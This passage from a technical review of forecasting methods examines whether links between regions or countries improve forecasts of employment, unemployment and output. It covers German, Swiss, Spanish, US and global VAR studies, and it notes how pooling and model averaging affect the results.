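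District-by-district tests gave similar results. In 2004, forecasts with border weights were significantly better than those from the model without lags in 72 districts and significantly worse in 47. The counts were 48 and 46 in 2005, and 60 and 63 in 2006. Each test used only twelve errors from a single forecast path, so many of these differences could be due to chance. In the published version (2010), Schanne and colleagues conclude that the spatial model does better than univariate methods or at least as well. The 2004 results support the stronger claim, but the 2005 and 2006 results support little more than equal performance.

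Longhi and Nijkamp (2005), in *Forecasting Regional Labour Market Developments Under Spatial Heterogeneity and Spatial Autocorrelation*, obtained more favourable results with even smaller units. They forecast employment in 326 West German regions and found that adding a spatial structure to non-spatial models improved short-term forecasts.

### Ten German regions with and without links

Schanne's later test comes much closer to isolating the links. It divides Germany into ten regions, each about the size of one or two federal states, and forecasts unemployment and employment three and twelve months ahead. The monthly data start in January 1996. The first forecasts use data up to July 2005, and the estimation sample grows one month at a time until December 2010, which gives 66 forecast dates.

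The global VAR uses monthly growth rates of unemployment and employment. Each region has one equation for each variable, containing last month's growth of both variables in that region and their average growth in the regions that border it. The two benchmarks fit a separate VAR to each region. One is in differences, which makes it the same model without the neighbour averages, and the other is in levels.

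Schanne ran all three models without an outside signal and with each of twelve signals in turn. The table gives the ratio of the global VAR's mean absolute percentage error to each benchmark's, averaged over the ten regions and all signal choices.

| Target and horizon | Against the VAR in levels | Against the VAR in differences |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 3 months | 0.914 | 0.979 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 0.891 | 0.987 |
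| Employment, 3 months | 0.911 | 0.935 |
| Employment, 12 months | Above 1 | 0.978 |

The last column shows how the links affect forecast errors. They reduced unemployment errors by about 2 percent at three months and 1 percent at twelve, and employment errors by about 6 and 2 percent. Squaring the ratios gives approximate MSFE reductions of 4 and 3 percent for unemployment and 13 and 4 percent for employment. These gains are net of estimation error. The two neighbour averages add two coefficients to each equation, and estimating them should raise the one-month-ahead MSFE by 1 to 2 percent with samples of this length.

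The gains varied a lot between regions. In three-month forecasts without a signal, the links cut the unemployment error from 3.35 to 3.07 percent in Bremen and Lower Saxony but raised it from 3.45 to 3.55 percent in Saxony. They generally improved unemployment forecasts in western Germany, except in Baden-Württemberg, and worsened them in the east. The largest gain for employment was in Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland, where the three-month error fell from 0.41 to 0.32 percent. This region is one of the smallest of the ten, and its neighbours include the larger Hesse and Baden-Württemberg.

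#### What differencing contributed

Most of the global VAR's advantage over the levels VAR in forecasting unemployment came from differencing. Dividing the two ratios for each horizon closely approximates the split. Three months ahead, differencing reduced the error by about 7 percent and the links by 2 percent. Twelve months ahead, differencing reduced it by about 10 percent and the links by 1 percent.

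For employment three months ahead, the order was reversed. Differencing contributed about 3 percent and the links about 6 percent. Twelve months ahead, differencing made the forecasts worse in some regions. The table shows the percentage errors for employment forecasts made without an outside signal.

| Region | VAR in levels | VAR in differences | Global VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin/Brandenburg | 1.69 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
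| Saxony | 2.24 | 2.74 | 2.66 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate/Saarland | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| Bavaria | 1.94 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The poor employment forecasts for Berlin/Brandenburg seem to result from differencing. Schanne attributes them to misleading information from other regions, but the table shows that the error rises from 1.69 to 3.00 percent when the model switches to differences, before it contains any links between regions. Adding the links then barely changes the error. In Saxony, adding them even recovers a little of the accuracy lost through differencing.

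It is less clear why differencing made the forecasts for Berlin and Brandenburg so much worse. A model in growth rates projects the region's past average growth forward, so if that average is wrong by 0.1 percentage points a month, the forecast level is off by about 1.2% after a year. A levels model pulls the forecast back towards the earlier level of employment. That would have helped if employment in the region was recovering from a long decline, although Schanne doesn't test this explanation.

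Berlin/Brandenburg also distorts the overall average. Without a signal, the global VAR's twelve-month employment errors averaged 1.01 times those of the levels VAR across all ten regions, but 0.93 times when Berlin/Brandenburg is excluded.

#### Why few signals helped

The twelve signals were the German share index, a wholesale index, four survey measures of business conditions and expectations, registered vacancies, participation in job-training and similar programmes, and four weather series. Only the ZEW research institute's survey measure of how financial experts judge the current economic situation made the twelve-month forecasts sizeably more accurate. The next table compares its contribution with that of the links, using average errors in percent across the ten regions.

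| Target, 12 months | VAR in differences | Global VAR | Reduction from links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, no signal | 10.96 | 10.82 | 1.2% |
| Unemployment, ZEW situation | 10.01 | 9.87 | 1.5% |
| Employment, no signal | 1.88 | 1.84 | 2.3% |
| Employment, ZEW situation | 1.77 | 1.73 | 2.7% |

The signal cut the unemployment error by about 9 percent, roughly seven times as much as the links did. The links helped about as much with the signal as without it, so the two gains seem largely separate. This suggests that the neighbour averages were probably not just a proxy for the national business cycle, or at least not for the part this survey measures.

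A similar survey of business managers by the ifo institute in Munich reduced the error in twelve-month unemployment forecasts by about 3 percent. Neither the corresponding surveys of expectations nor share prices helped significantly. Rainfall did about as well as the ifo survey, which suggests that small gains in this test may be due to chance.

Three months ahead, no signal significantly improved the forecasts of both employment and unemployment. Adding vacancies cut the unemployment error by about 8 percent but made employment forecasts slightly worse. The vacancy figures start only in 2000, so the model with vacancies leaves out the 1990s, and some of its advantage for unemployment may come from using more recent data. Twelve months ahead, that advantage disappeared, and the employment error was about 9 percent larger than without a signal.

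The test period is the most obvious of several plausible reasons for the weak results. German output fell by about 5 percent in the 2009 recession while unemployment hardly reacted, so signals of output and sales predicted employment poorly. A region's own recent labour market data may also already contain much of the information in the signals.

Schanne's method of choosing lead times may have added noise, because it can easily pick up coincidental correlations. For each region and target, Schanne searched leads from zero to 36 months and used the three at which a signal correlated most strongly with the target. For share prices and unemployment in Bavaria, these were 28, 4 and 5 months. Schanne reports a single set of leads for the whole study, so the search probably included data from the test period. Most of the signals failed even though this should have favoured them.

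The ranking of the models also changed over time. Separate VARs with a signal sometimes forecast very well for a while and then very badly. The VAR with vacancies as its signal was among the best for Baden-Württemberg in 2009 but extremely inaccurate in early 2008 and in 2010. The global VAR rarely matched the best separate VARs, but it made fewer large errors. Schanne sees this lower sensitivity to the choice of signal as the global VAR's main advantage.

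### Long Swiss and shorter Spanish samples

In *Short-Run Regional Forecasts*, Mayor-Fernández and Patuelli compared two linked models of unemployment rates in 26 Swiss cantons and 47 Spanish provinces. They used monthly Swiss data starting in 1975 and quarterly Spanish data starting in 1977 to forecast one period ahead throughout 2007 and 2008.

A spatial VAR gives each region its own coefficients on its past unemployment and on its neighbours' current and past average unemployment. Spatial filtering instead describes the differences between regions with a few map patterns, such as a north-south gradient. These patterns let both the average unemployment rate and its persistence vary across the country without a separate estimate for every region.

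In Switzerland, the spatial VAR's MSFE was about 37 percent lower, averaged over the 24 months. In Spain it was 3 percent higher, but only because of the last quarter of 2008, when the financial crisis hit the labour market. Without that quarter it was 3 percent lower. Most tests showed no significant difference between the models in either country.

Mayor-Fernández and Patuelli attribute the Swiss result to the length of the sample relative to the number of regions. That is probably only part of the reason. Estimating the four coefficients of a spatial VAR equation adds about 1 percent to the MSFE with 380 months of data and 3 percent with 120 quarters. The difference is much too small to explain a gap of 37 percent. Swiss unemployment was also lower and less volatile, and forecasting one month ahead is easier than forecasting one quarter ahead.

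Mayor and Patuelli (2015) later added French regions and longer horizons in *Spatial Panel Data Forecasting over Different Horizons, Cross-Sectional and Temporal Dimensions*. They found that the spatial VAR's advantage shrank as the horizon grew, until spatial filtering became the better choice. Neither study includes a model without links between regions, so forecasters can use them to choose between linked models but not to decide whether to link the regions at all.

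### National information for American states

Evidence from US states suggests that national information can greatly improve regional forecasts, even when the model includes no links between individual states. *Forecasting US state-level employment growth* (Rapach and Strauss, 2012) compares three methods with an AR model in all 50 states. The first averages the forecasts of many small models, each with a different predictor. The second starts with all the predictors, drops the insignificant ones, repeats this on many artificial samples and averages the resulting forecasts. The third forecasts national employment growth and multiplies that forecast by each state's usual sensitivity to national growth.

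*Forecasting Regional and Industry-Level Variables* (Rapach, 2011) describes the design in more detail. The data are quarterly from 1976 to 2010 and include eleven national and regional predictors. The forecasts cover 1990 to 2010. Averaging the small models' forecasts beat the AR model in 49 of the 50 states. The method based on national growth had very large gains in some states but did much worse than the AR model in a few. Combining all three methods was safer and beat the AR model in nearly every state.

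Choosing a single predictor in advance was much riskier. In Michigan, adding house-price growth to the AR model raised the two-quarter-ahead MSFE by 13 percent, while adding growth in housing permits lowered it by 6 percent. The two seem equally sensible predictors of a state's employment.

In national recessions, the MSFE of Rapach and Strauss's combined forecast was 40 percent below the AR model's, averaged over the states. A joint VARX could also beat the AR model by a wide margin in a recession, simply because other states' employment reflects the national downturn.

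American results also depend on which version of the data the test uses. *Predicting Benchmarked US State Employment Data in Realtime* (Brave, Gascon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study of state revisions, reports that revisions to twelve-month payroll growth average 0.6 percentage points for states and 0.2 for the nation. A test on revised figures may therefore overstate how much neighbouring states' latest growth would help a forecaster who has only the unrevised figures.

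### Horizon, region size and sample length

Only three of these studies report figures for models with and without links that are otherwise similar:

| Study | Regions | Months for estimation | Horizon | Effect of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engemann and colleagues | 7 states | 156 | Up to about 2 years | Little at first, large gains later |
| Engemann and colleagues | 18 cities | 156 | Up to about 2 years | Mixed at first, gains later |
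| Schanne and colleagues | 176 districts | 72 to 96 | Average of months 1 to 12 | From 11% smaller errors to 2% larger |
| Schanne | 10 regions | 115 to 180 | 3 months | 2% and 6% smaller errors |
| Schanne | 10 regions | 115 to 180 | 12 months | 1% and 2% smaller errors |

The gain in accuracy grew with the forecast horizon in the American tests but shrank in Schanne's German tests. The German pattern would be expected from a model of growth rates, because a neighbour's growth last month mainly affects the next few months. As new shocks accumulate over the year, that early gain becomes smaller relative to the total error.

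Engemann and colleagues model employment levels, which may explain the difference. A linked model in levels can use long-run relations between states. But separate AR models in levels can drift towards the wrong long-run path, in which case part of the linked model's gain would come from how it treats trends. Schanne found no stable long-run relations between the German regions, and those that appeared in one sample tended to disappear in another. The German result therefore seems the safer guide for a forecaster who models growth rates.

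The results show no clear pattern by region size. Smaller regions should have stronger links with their neighbours, yet the results for cities and small districts were less consistent than those for states. One reason may be that a single factory closure or storm affects a small region's figures far more than its neighbours' growth does. Small regions also tend to be numerous, so forecasters must rely more on weights that may be wrong.

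Events during the sample period mattered more than the sample's length. For the German districts, the links improved forecasts most in 2004, when the models had the fewest months of data, and worsened them in 2006, when the models had the most. The extra two years included the reform, which probably hurt accuracy more than the additional observations helped.

### Recent work and current practice in Germany

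Some of the more recent research uses regional labour-market data to forecast national outcomes. Basistha (2023), in *Estimation of short‐run predictive factor for US growth using state employment data*, extracted a common factor from the employment figures of selected states. Forecasts of national income growth using this factor had a mean squared forecast error 14 to 20 percent lower than those of the alternatives. This shows that employment data from some states contain early information about the national economy, but not that they help to forecast other states' economies.

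The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the German employment agency's research institute, published both of the German studies by Schanne and now uses regional links as one ingredient among several. Heining, Jahn and colleagues (2025), in *Regional Labour Market Forecasts*, describe how it produces its forecasts for the federal states and labour-market districts:

1. The institute estimates nine time-series models. Three of them include links between regions, and one of these three, in use since 2011, also connects unemployment where people live with employment where they work. Another model uses flows into and out of work, which helps most at turning points.
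2. It averages the models, keeping for each region only those whose forecasts are fairly close to the forecast for Germany. It then adjusts the regional forecasts to match the national one.
3. Staff in the ten regional offices compare the results with their own assessments and can allow for unusual local events.

Averaging is safer than choosing one model because no single model was the most accurate every year, and the links improved forecasts in some regions but not in others. The adjustment to the national forecast supplies much of the national information. However, the second step of this approach may discard the one model that correctly predicts that a region will depart from the national trend.

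The margins of error are still wide. In September 2025 the institute forecast that unemployment in Bavaria would average 314,700 in 2026, with about a two-thirds chance that the figure would be between 286,800 and 342,600, or within about 9 percent of the forecast. In Schanne's test, the links reduced the average error of a year-ahead unemployment forecast from 10.96 to 10.82 percent.

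## Evidence from output and multi-country models

Studies of regional output report larger gains from regional links than Schanne's labour-market test does. Their forecast errors were 8 or 9 percent smaller one year ahead and more than 40 percent smaller five years ahead. But these studies also pool data across regions, which can improve forecasts even when no region affects another. The best-known test on countries has a similar problem, because its success depended heavily on averaging many models.

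### German states and Chinese provinces

Kholodilin, Siliverstovs and Kooths (2008), in *A Dynamic Panel Data Approach to the Forecasting of the GDP*, forecast annual real GDP growth for all 16 German states at once. They compared a benchmark of separate AR models for each state with panel models that pool the states' data, some of which also allow for spatial dependence between states. They found that both pooling the data and allowing for this dependence improved the forecasts substantially.

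*Does Accounting for Spatial Effects Help Forecasting the Growth of Chinese Provinces?* (Girardin and Kholodilin, 2009) applies the same approach to China and reaches the same conclusion. The published version, *How helpful are spatial effects in forecasting the growth of Chinese provinces?* (2011), covers 31 provinces and lets the spatial effects differ between the coast and the interior.

Both studies state the gain from spatial effects as a reduction in the root MSFE. The last column converts it to the MSFE.

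| Regions | Horizon | Cut in root MSFE | Cut in MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 German states | 1 year | About 9% | About 17% |
| 16 German states | 5 years | Over 40% | Over 64% |
| 31 Chinese provinces | 1 year | About 8% | About 15% |
| 31 Chinese provinces | 13 and 14 years | Over 25% | Over 44% |

#### How much pooling could explain

These gains are hard to interpret without knowing what pooling alone achieved. Suppose there are 12 annual observations for each of 16 states, which all have the same constant and lag coefficient, independent shocks and no spillovers. By the break-even approximation, estimating two coefficients for each state raises the expected squared error by about 17 percent. Estimating them once from all the data raises it by only 1 percent. Pooling therefore cuts the root MSFE by about 7 percent, or by 3 percent if each state keeps its own constant. Pooling could then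 account for most of a 9 percent gain over separate AR models.

The right benchmark for spatial effects is the same panel model without them. If the root MSFE is 1.00 for separate AR models, 0.93 for the pooled panel and 0.90 for the panel with spatial effects, the spatial effects reduce it by about 3 percent, and pooling accounts for the rest of the 10 percent reduction.

The gains at long horizons are even less likely to come from ordinary spillovers. In a stable model of growth rates, a forecast five years ahead is close to the region's average growth, whatever its neighbours did last year. If the largest eigenvalue is 0.6, at most about 8 percent of today's departure from the average remains after five periods. Yet a 40 percent reduction in root MSFE means that the MSFE of the model without spatial effects was at least 2.8 times as large.

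More plausibly, this model's estimate of average growth was wrong. Eastern Germany grew quickly after reunification and then slowed, so a model fitted to one eastern state could easily project too much of the boom into the future. Information from other states would lower that forecast. This is a real benefit, but a forecaster might get most of it by shrinking each state's estimated average growth towards the national average. Long horizons also leave few independent tests, because 13-year-ahead forecasts made in consecutive years share 12 years of shocks.

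#### Smaller European regions

Lehmann and Wohlrabe note that nearly all output studies use fairly large regions such as states, with a prominent exception being a study of 255 European regions by Baltagi and colleagues (2014). Lehmann and Wohlrabe report that this study forecast output per worker one and two years ahead, and that a dynamic spatial panel did better than standard estimators, both those with spatial effects and those without. A dynamic spatial panel combines a region's own past with links to other regions and estimates shared coefficients from all the data. Its advantage over other spatial estimators suggests that the way a forecaster estimates the links matters, as well as whether the model includes them.

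### When national and foreign indicators help

Kopoin and colleagues (2013) used factor models to test whether information from outside Quebec and Ontario improves forecasts of each province's quarterly GDP up to three years ahead. According to Lehmann and Wohlrabe's summary, national and international indicators helped at horizons of up to a year, but only regional information mattered at longer horizons.

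The first part of this result is what we would expect from a VARX. In the example with North and South, a one-unit rise in the signal that lasts one quarter adds 0.3 points to North's growth in that quarter, 0.17 in the next and only about 0.06 in the fourth. The forecaster also knows less about the signal at longer horizons. A province's own data may remain useful because they show its average growth rate, which can differ from the national average for many years.

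German studies of state output also found that outside indicators improved short-run forecasts. Wenzel (2013) found that using regional business surveys reduced one-year-ahead forecast errors for all 16 states. For Saxony, Baden-Württemberg and eastern Germany, Lehmann and Wohlrabe got the best results by averaging forecasts from many models, at horizons of up to four quarters. Forecasters predicting next year's output therefore have good reason to try surveys and national indicators before estimating links between individual regions.

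### Estimating regional output from the national figure

Forecasters can also use national data to estimate past regional growth before statisticians publish it. In the United Kingdom, quarterly national output figures appear well before the annual regional accounts. National growth is approximately a weighted average of regional growth, so an unexpected national figure is evidence about growth in every region.

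Let $g$ be national growth, $\hat g$ the national forecast implied by the regional ones, and $e_i$ and $e_g$ the errors in the forecasts for region $i$ and the nation. The updated estimate for region $i$ is

$$\hat y_i^{\text{new}} = \hat y_i + \frac{\text{Cov}(e_i, e_g)}{\text{Var}(e_g)}\,(g - \hat g)$$

Suppose North and South are equal halves of the nation. Growth forecasts of 1.5 percent for North and 0.7 percent for South imply national growth of 1.1 percent, but the published figure is 1.6 percent. If the two regional forecast errors have the same variance, both estimates rise by 0.5 points, to 2.0 and 1.2 percent. If the errors are independent and have a variance of 2 for North and 1 for South, more of the national error probably comes from North, so its estimate rises by 0.67 points and South's by 0.33.

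The table shows how much of each region's error variance remains after this update, for regions of equal size with equal error variances.

| Correlation between regional errors | 2 regions | 10 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 36% |

When shocks are strongly correlated, using the national figure reduces uncertainty far more than modelling lagged spillovers usually does. With a correlation of 0.6, South's past growth reduced North's error variance by only 2.7 percent. But using the national figure requires the covariances between regional errors, which are hard to estimate from 20 years of annual data.

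The forecaster can get a full quarterly history by treating regional output as unobserved in a mixed-frequency VAR. The estimates must match the national figure in each quarter and each region's annual figure once it appears. They are useful for describing a region's current state but poor for testing links between regions. In the example with equal variances, both estimates rise by 0.5 points even if the whole surprise came from North.

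### A global VAR for 33 countries

Pesaran and colleagues ran the most detailed of these multi-country tests. Their global VAR covers 33 countries that produce about 90 percent of world output. It combines eight euro-area members into a single economy, which leaves 26 units. Most units have equations for output, inflation, the real exchange rate and a short-term interest rate. Nineteen also include share prices, and 12 include a long-term interest rate. With the oil price, the system has 134 variables.

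The estimation data begin in 1979, and the forecasts cover the eight quarters of 2004 and 2005. For each forecast, Pesaran and colleagues added the latest quarter and estimated the models again. Because they doubted that any one specification would suit every country, they used 19 versions of the global VAR:

- Two have long-run relations for every economy. One of them takes these relations from economic theory, such as the idea that exchange rates adjust to differences in prices.
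- Eight have long-run relations only for ten industrialised economies and China.
- Nine have no long-run relations and model only changes.

They estimated each version on ten windows, which started in consecutive quarters from early 1979 to mid-1981. This gave 190 forecasts of every variable in each period, which they averaged with equal weights.

#### Results by variable

The table leaves out Latin America and gives average root MSFEs divided by those of an AR model with one lag. "Single" is the global VAR with long-run relations estimated from the data, averaged over the ten windows. "Averaged" combines all 19 versions and all ten windows. "Drift" is a random walk that adds the average past change to the latest value.

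| Variable | Single, 1 quarter | Averaged, 1 quarter | Drift, 1 quarter | Single, 4 quarters | Averaged, 4 quarters | Drift, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Short-term interest rate | 1.49 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Long-term interest rate | 1.29 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
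| Real share prices | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Real exchange rate | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

One quarter ahead, the single global VAR did worse than the AR model for all six variables. The averaged forecast beat the AR model for four of them and had the smallest errors for output and inflation. Four quarters ahead, for every variable except inflation, the averaged forecast was slightly worse than the random walk with drift, which uses no information from other countries or from other variables in the same country.

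The single model did better in the industrialised economies and China. Its errors in forecasting output one quarter ahead there were about 7 percent smaller than the AR model's and about the same as those of the random walk with drift. Averaging reduced the single model's errors by another 10 percent.

For the five Latin American countries, by contrast, the published averages imply that the averaged forecast's one-quarter-ahead errors were larger than those of a random walk without drift, more than twice as large for inflation and about nine times as large for short-term interest rates. Several of these countries had gone through hyperinflation during the estimation period, and the global VAR adjusted too slowly to the calmer years that followed, while the random walk started from the latest value.

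The test was also small, with only eight forecasts for one quarter ahead and at most five for four quarters ahead, and it covered what Pesaran and colleagues call a rather quiet period in financial markets. Their output data were collected at the end of 2006, so the models used revised figures that no forecaster had in 2004. They also constructed quarterly output for China and Saudi Arabia from annual figures throughout, so China's very small output errors may partly reflect a smooth constructed series.

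The significance tests also treat differences in forecast accuracy as independent across countries. Across all 26 economies, the test statistic for output against the random walk with drift was 1.70 in favour of the averaged forecast, just enough for significance at the 5 percent level. If the differences had equal variances and a correlation of only 0.1 between countries, the correct statistic would be about 0.9.

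### What averaging contributed

Outside Latin America, averaging forecasts across models reduced root mean square errors one quarter ahead by 11 percent for output, 16 percent for inflation, 40 percent for short-term interest rates and 27 percent for share prices, relative to the single model. The single model was less accurate than the AR model for all these variables, so the averaged forecast's advantage over the AR model came entirely from combining the single model with the other versions.

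The average was also safer than picking one version. Across all countries, it beat a mean of about 67 percent of the 190 individual forecasts of output one quarter ahead. It beat all 190 for the United States but only 48 percent for Japan. Some version usually beat the average, but it was a different version in each country, and a forecaster in 2003 couldn't have known which to choose.

Part of the gain is the ordinary benefit of averaging errors that partly cancel. If $n$ forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average has an MSFE of

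$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the MSFE of each forecast. With 19 forecasts and a correlation of 0.95, the MSFE falls by about 5 percent. The observed fall for output was about 21 percent, which would require a correlation of only about 0.78.

The choice of models probably explains some of the rest. Nine of the 19 versions have no long-run relations, so their forecasts don't respond to long-run gaps. Giving every version equal weight therefore works much like shrinkage. It cuts the adjustment to long-run gaps by about half in the industrialised economies and China, where ten versions include that adjustment, and by about nine tenths in the other countries, where only two do.

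In two of the 19 versions, the links between countries have almost no effect on the point forecasts, which are close to those of the random walk with drift. These versions relate each country's change only to a constant and to foreign changes in the same quarter. Solving the equations for all countries together leaves no past data on the right-hand side, so each variable's predicted change is a constant close to its historical average.

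Averaging over windows probably contributed much less. At the end of 2003, the longest window had 100 quarters of data and the shortest had 91, so all ten windows produced similar estimates. Pesaran and colleagues also found that averaging the benchmark models over windows barely changed their results.

These results don't show how much the links between countries contributed to forecast accuracy. Measuring that would require averaging forecasts from the same 19 versions and ten windows without the foreign variables, so that the forecasts with and without those variables both benefited from averaging. Pesaran and colleagues left the value of global interactions for individual economies to future work.

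#### Fewer countries and fewer variables

A second exercise, designed to test financial variables, offers a hint about the links between economies. Pesaran and colleagues removed the five Latin American countries from the system and reselected the lags and long-run relations. For the remaining 21 economies, the averaged forecast's root mean square error one quarter ahead fell from 0.771 to 0.622 percent for output and from 0.685 to 0.547 percent for inflation. Errors hardly changed for the industrialised economies and China, so the improvement came from the other ten.

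Data from countries with a history of hyperinflation may have made the forecasts for their trading partners worse, but the new lags and long-run relations may explain the change instead. When Pesaran and colleagues also removed share prices and long-term interest rates, and chose the specification again, the errors rose back to 0.771 and 0.675. Most of the ten economies already had no long-term interest rate in the model. Such large swings suggest the average depends heavily on how the model treats a few smaller economies.

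The financial variables made little difference in the industrialised economies and China, where the average output error was 0.522 percent with or without them. Removing both raised the error from 0.182 to 0.201 percent in the United States and from 0.226 to 0.264 percent in Canada, but lowered it from 0.250 to 0.207 percent in the euro area. At the one-quarter horizon, none of the differences between the three specifications was statistically significant for the country groups tested. These mixed results are a reason to check each extra variable region by region before adding it to every equation in a regional model.

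### Tests for unstable coefficients

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the global VAR study in 2009 together with several comments and a rejoinder. Later work examined whether the model's coefficients were stable enough for forecasting. Ericsson and Reisman, in *Evaluating a Global Vector Autoregression for Forecasting*, applied a method called impulse indicator saturation to the 134 equations of the original model, estimated on 97 quarters of data up to 2003. An impulse indicator is a dummy for a single quarter. A regression can't include one for every quarter at once, so the method works in blocks:

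1. Add a dummy for each quarter in the first half of the sample, and keep the significant ones.
2. Do the same for the second half.
3. Estimate the equation with all the dummies kept so far, and again keep only the significant ones.

The software Ericsson and Reisman used repeats this with many different blocks. At the 0.1 percent significance level, a correctly specified equation has only about a one-in-ten chance of keeping any dummy. Chance alone would produce dummies in about 13 of the 134 equations, but they found them in 99.

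Some of the dummies match known events. The equation for the Swedish exchange rate needed one for the fourth quarter of 1982, when Sweden devalued its currency by 15.9 percent. The equation for American output needed two in the early 1980s, after oil prices rose and monetary policy tightened. The equation for Brazilian inflation needed 14, all before 1995, by which time a long period of very high inflation had just ended.

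These cases need different remedies. A dummy is enough for the Swedish devaluation, and the American dummies may stand in for missing economic variables. Brazil's equation has a deeper problem, because inflation behaved differently before and after the mid-1990s. Averaging over windows couldn't have solved this, because all ten windows started by mid-1981 and so included the hyperinflation. A window starting in 1995 would have excluded it but left only nine years of data for the first forecasts.

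Earlier tests of the same model had found little instability in its coefficients but changing error variances in 47 percent of the equations. Ericsson and Reisman suggest that their method may be better at detecting breaks, especially near the ends of the sample. But a few unusually large shocks can also produce significant dummies when the coefficients are constant, so the 99 rejections don't mean that 99 equations had changing coefficients. Ericsson and Reisman's results show that the global VAR could be better specified, but they didn't produce forecasts from a corrected model, so we don't know how much more accurate it would be.

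### The pandemic and later inflation

The forecasts for 2004 and 2005 provide little evidence of how country links perform when a shock hits every economy at once. More recent multi-country work has mostly tested other features. The G7 study of uncertainty measures used data up to 2024 but gave each country its own model, while the International Labour Organization's model for 189 countries pools coefficients but omits spillovers.

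The Latin American results suggest what to watch for when forecasting the inflation of 2021 and 2022. If a model is fitted mainly to years of stable inflation, its forecasts may return to the old average too quickly, whereas a random walk starts from the latest figure. A global VAR could do better if inflation rose first in some countries and their past values helped to predict it elsewhere. But it could also attribute the effects of a common rise in energy prices to spillovers between countries. A test covering these years should therefore include the same energy prices in the models with and without links between countries, and report errors separately for 2020, the rise in inflation and its decline.

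Pretrained time-series models learn general patterns from large collections of data before a forecaster applies them to a new series. If their training data included the test period, the comparison isn't out of sample. Leaving out the regional series isn't enough, because national employment for spring 2020 would reveal much of what happened in every region. The test should start after the training data end, which often leaves a short sample. With eight quarters and the assumptions from the earlier example of a 6 percent gain, the standard error of the MSFE difference for one region would be about 0.17, so only a gain of nearly 30 percent would be significant. A pretrained model that uses only each region's own past is a stronger benchmark for a VARX with regional links, but it doesn't provide evidence about the links themselves.
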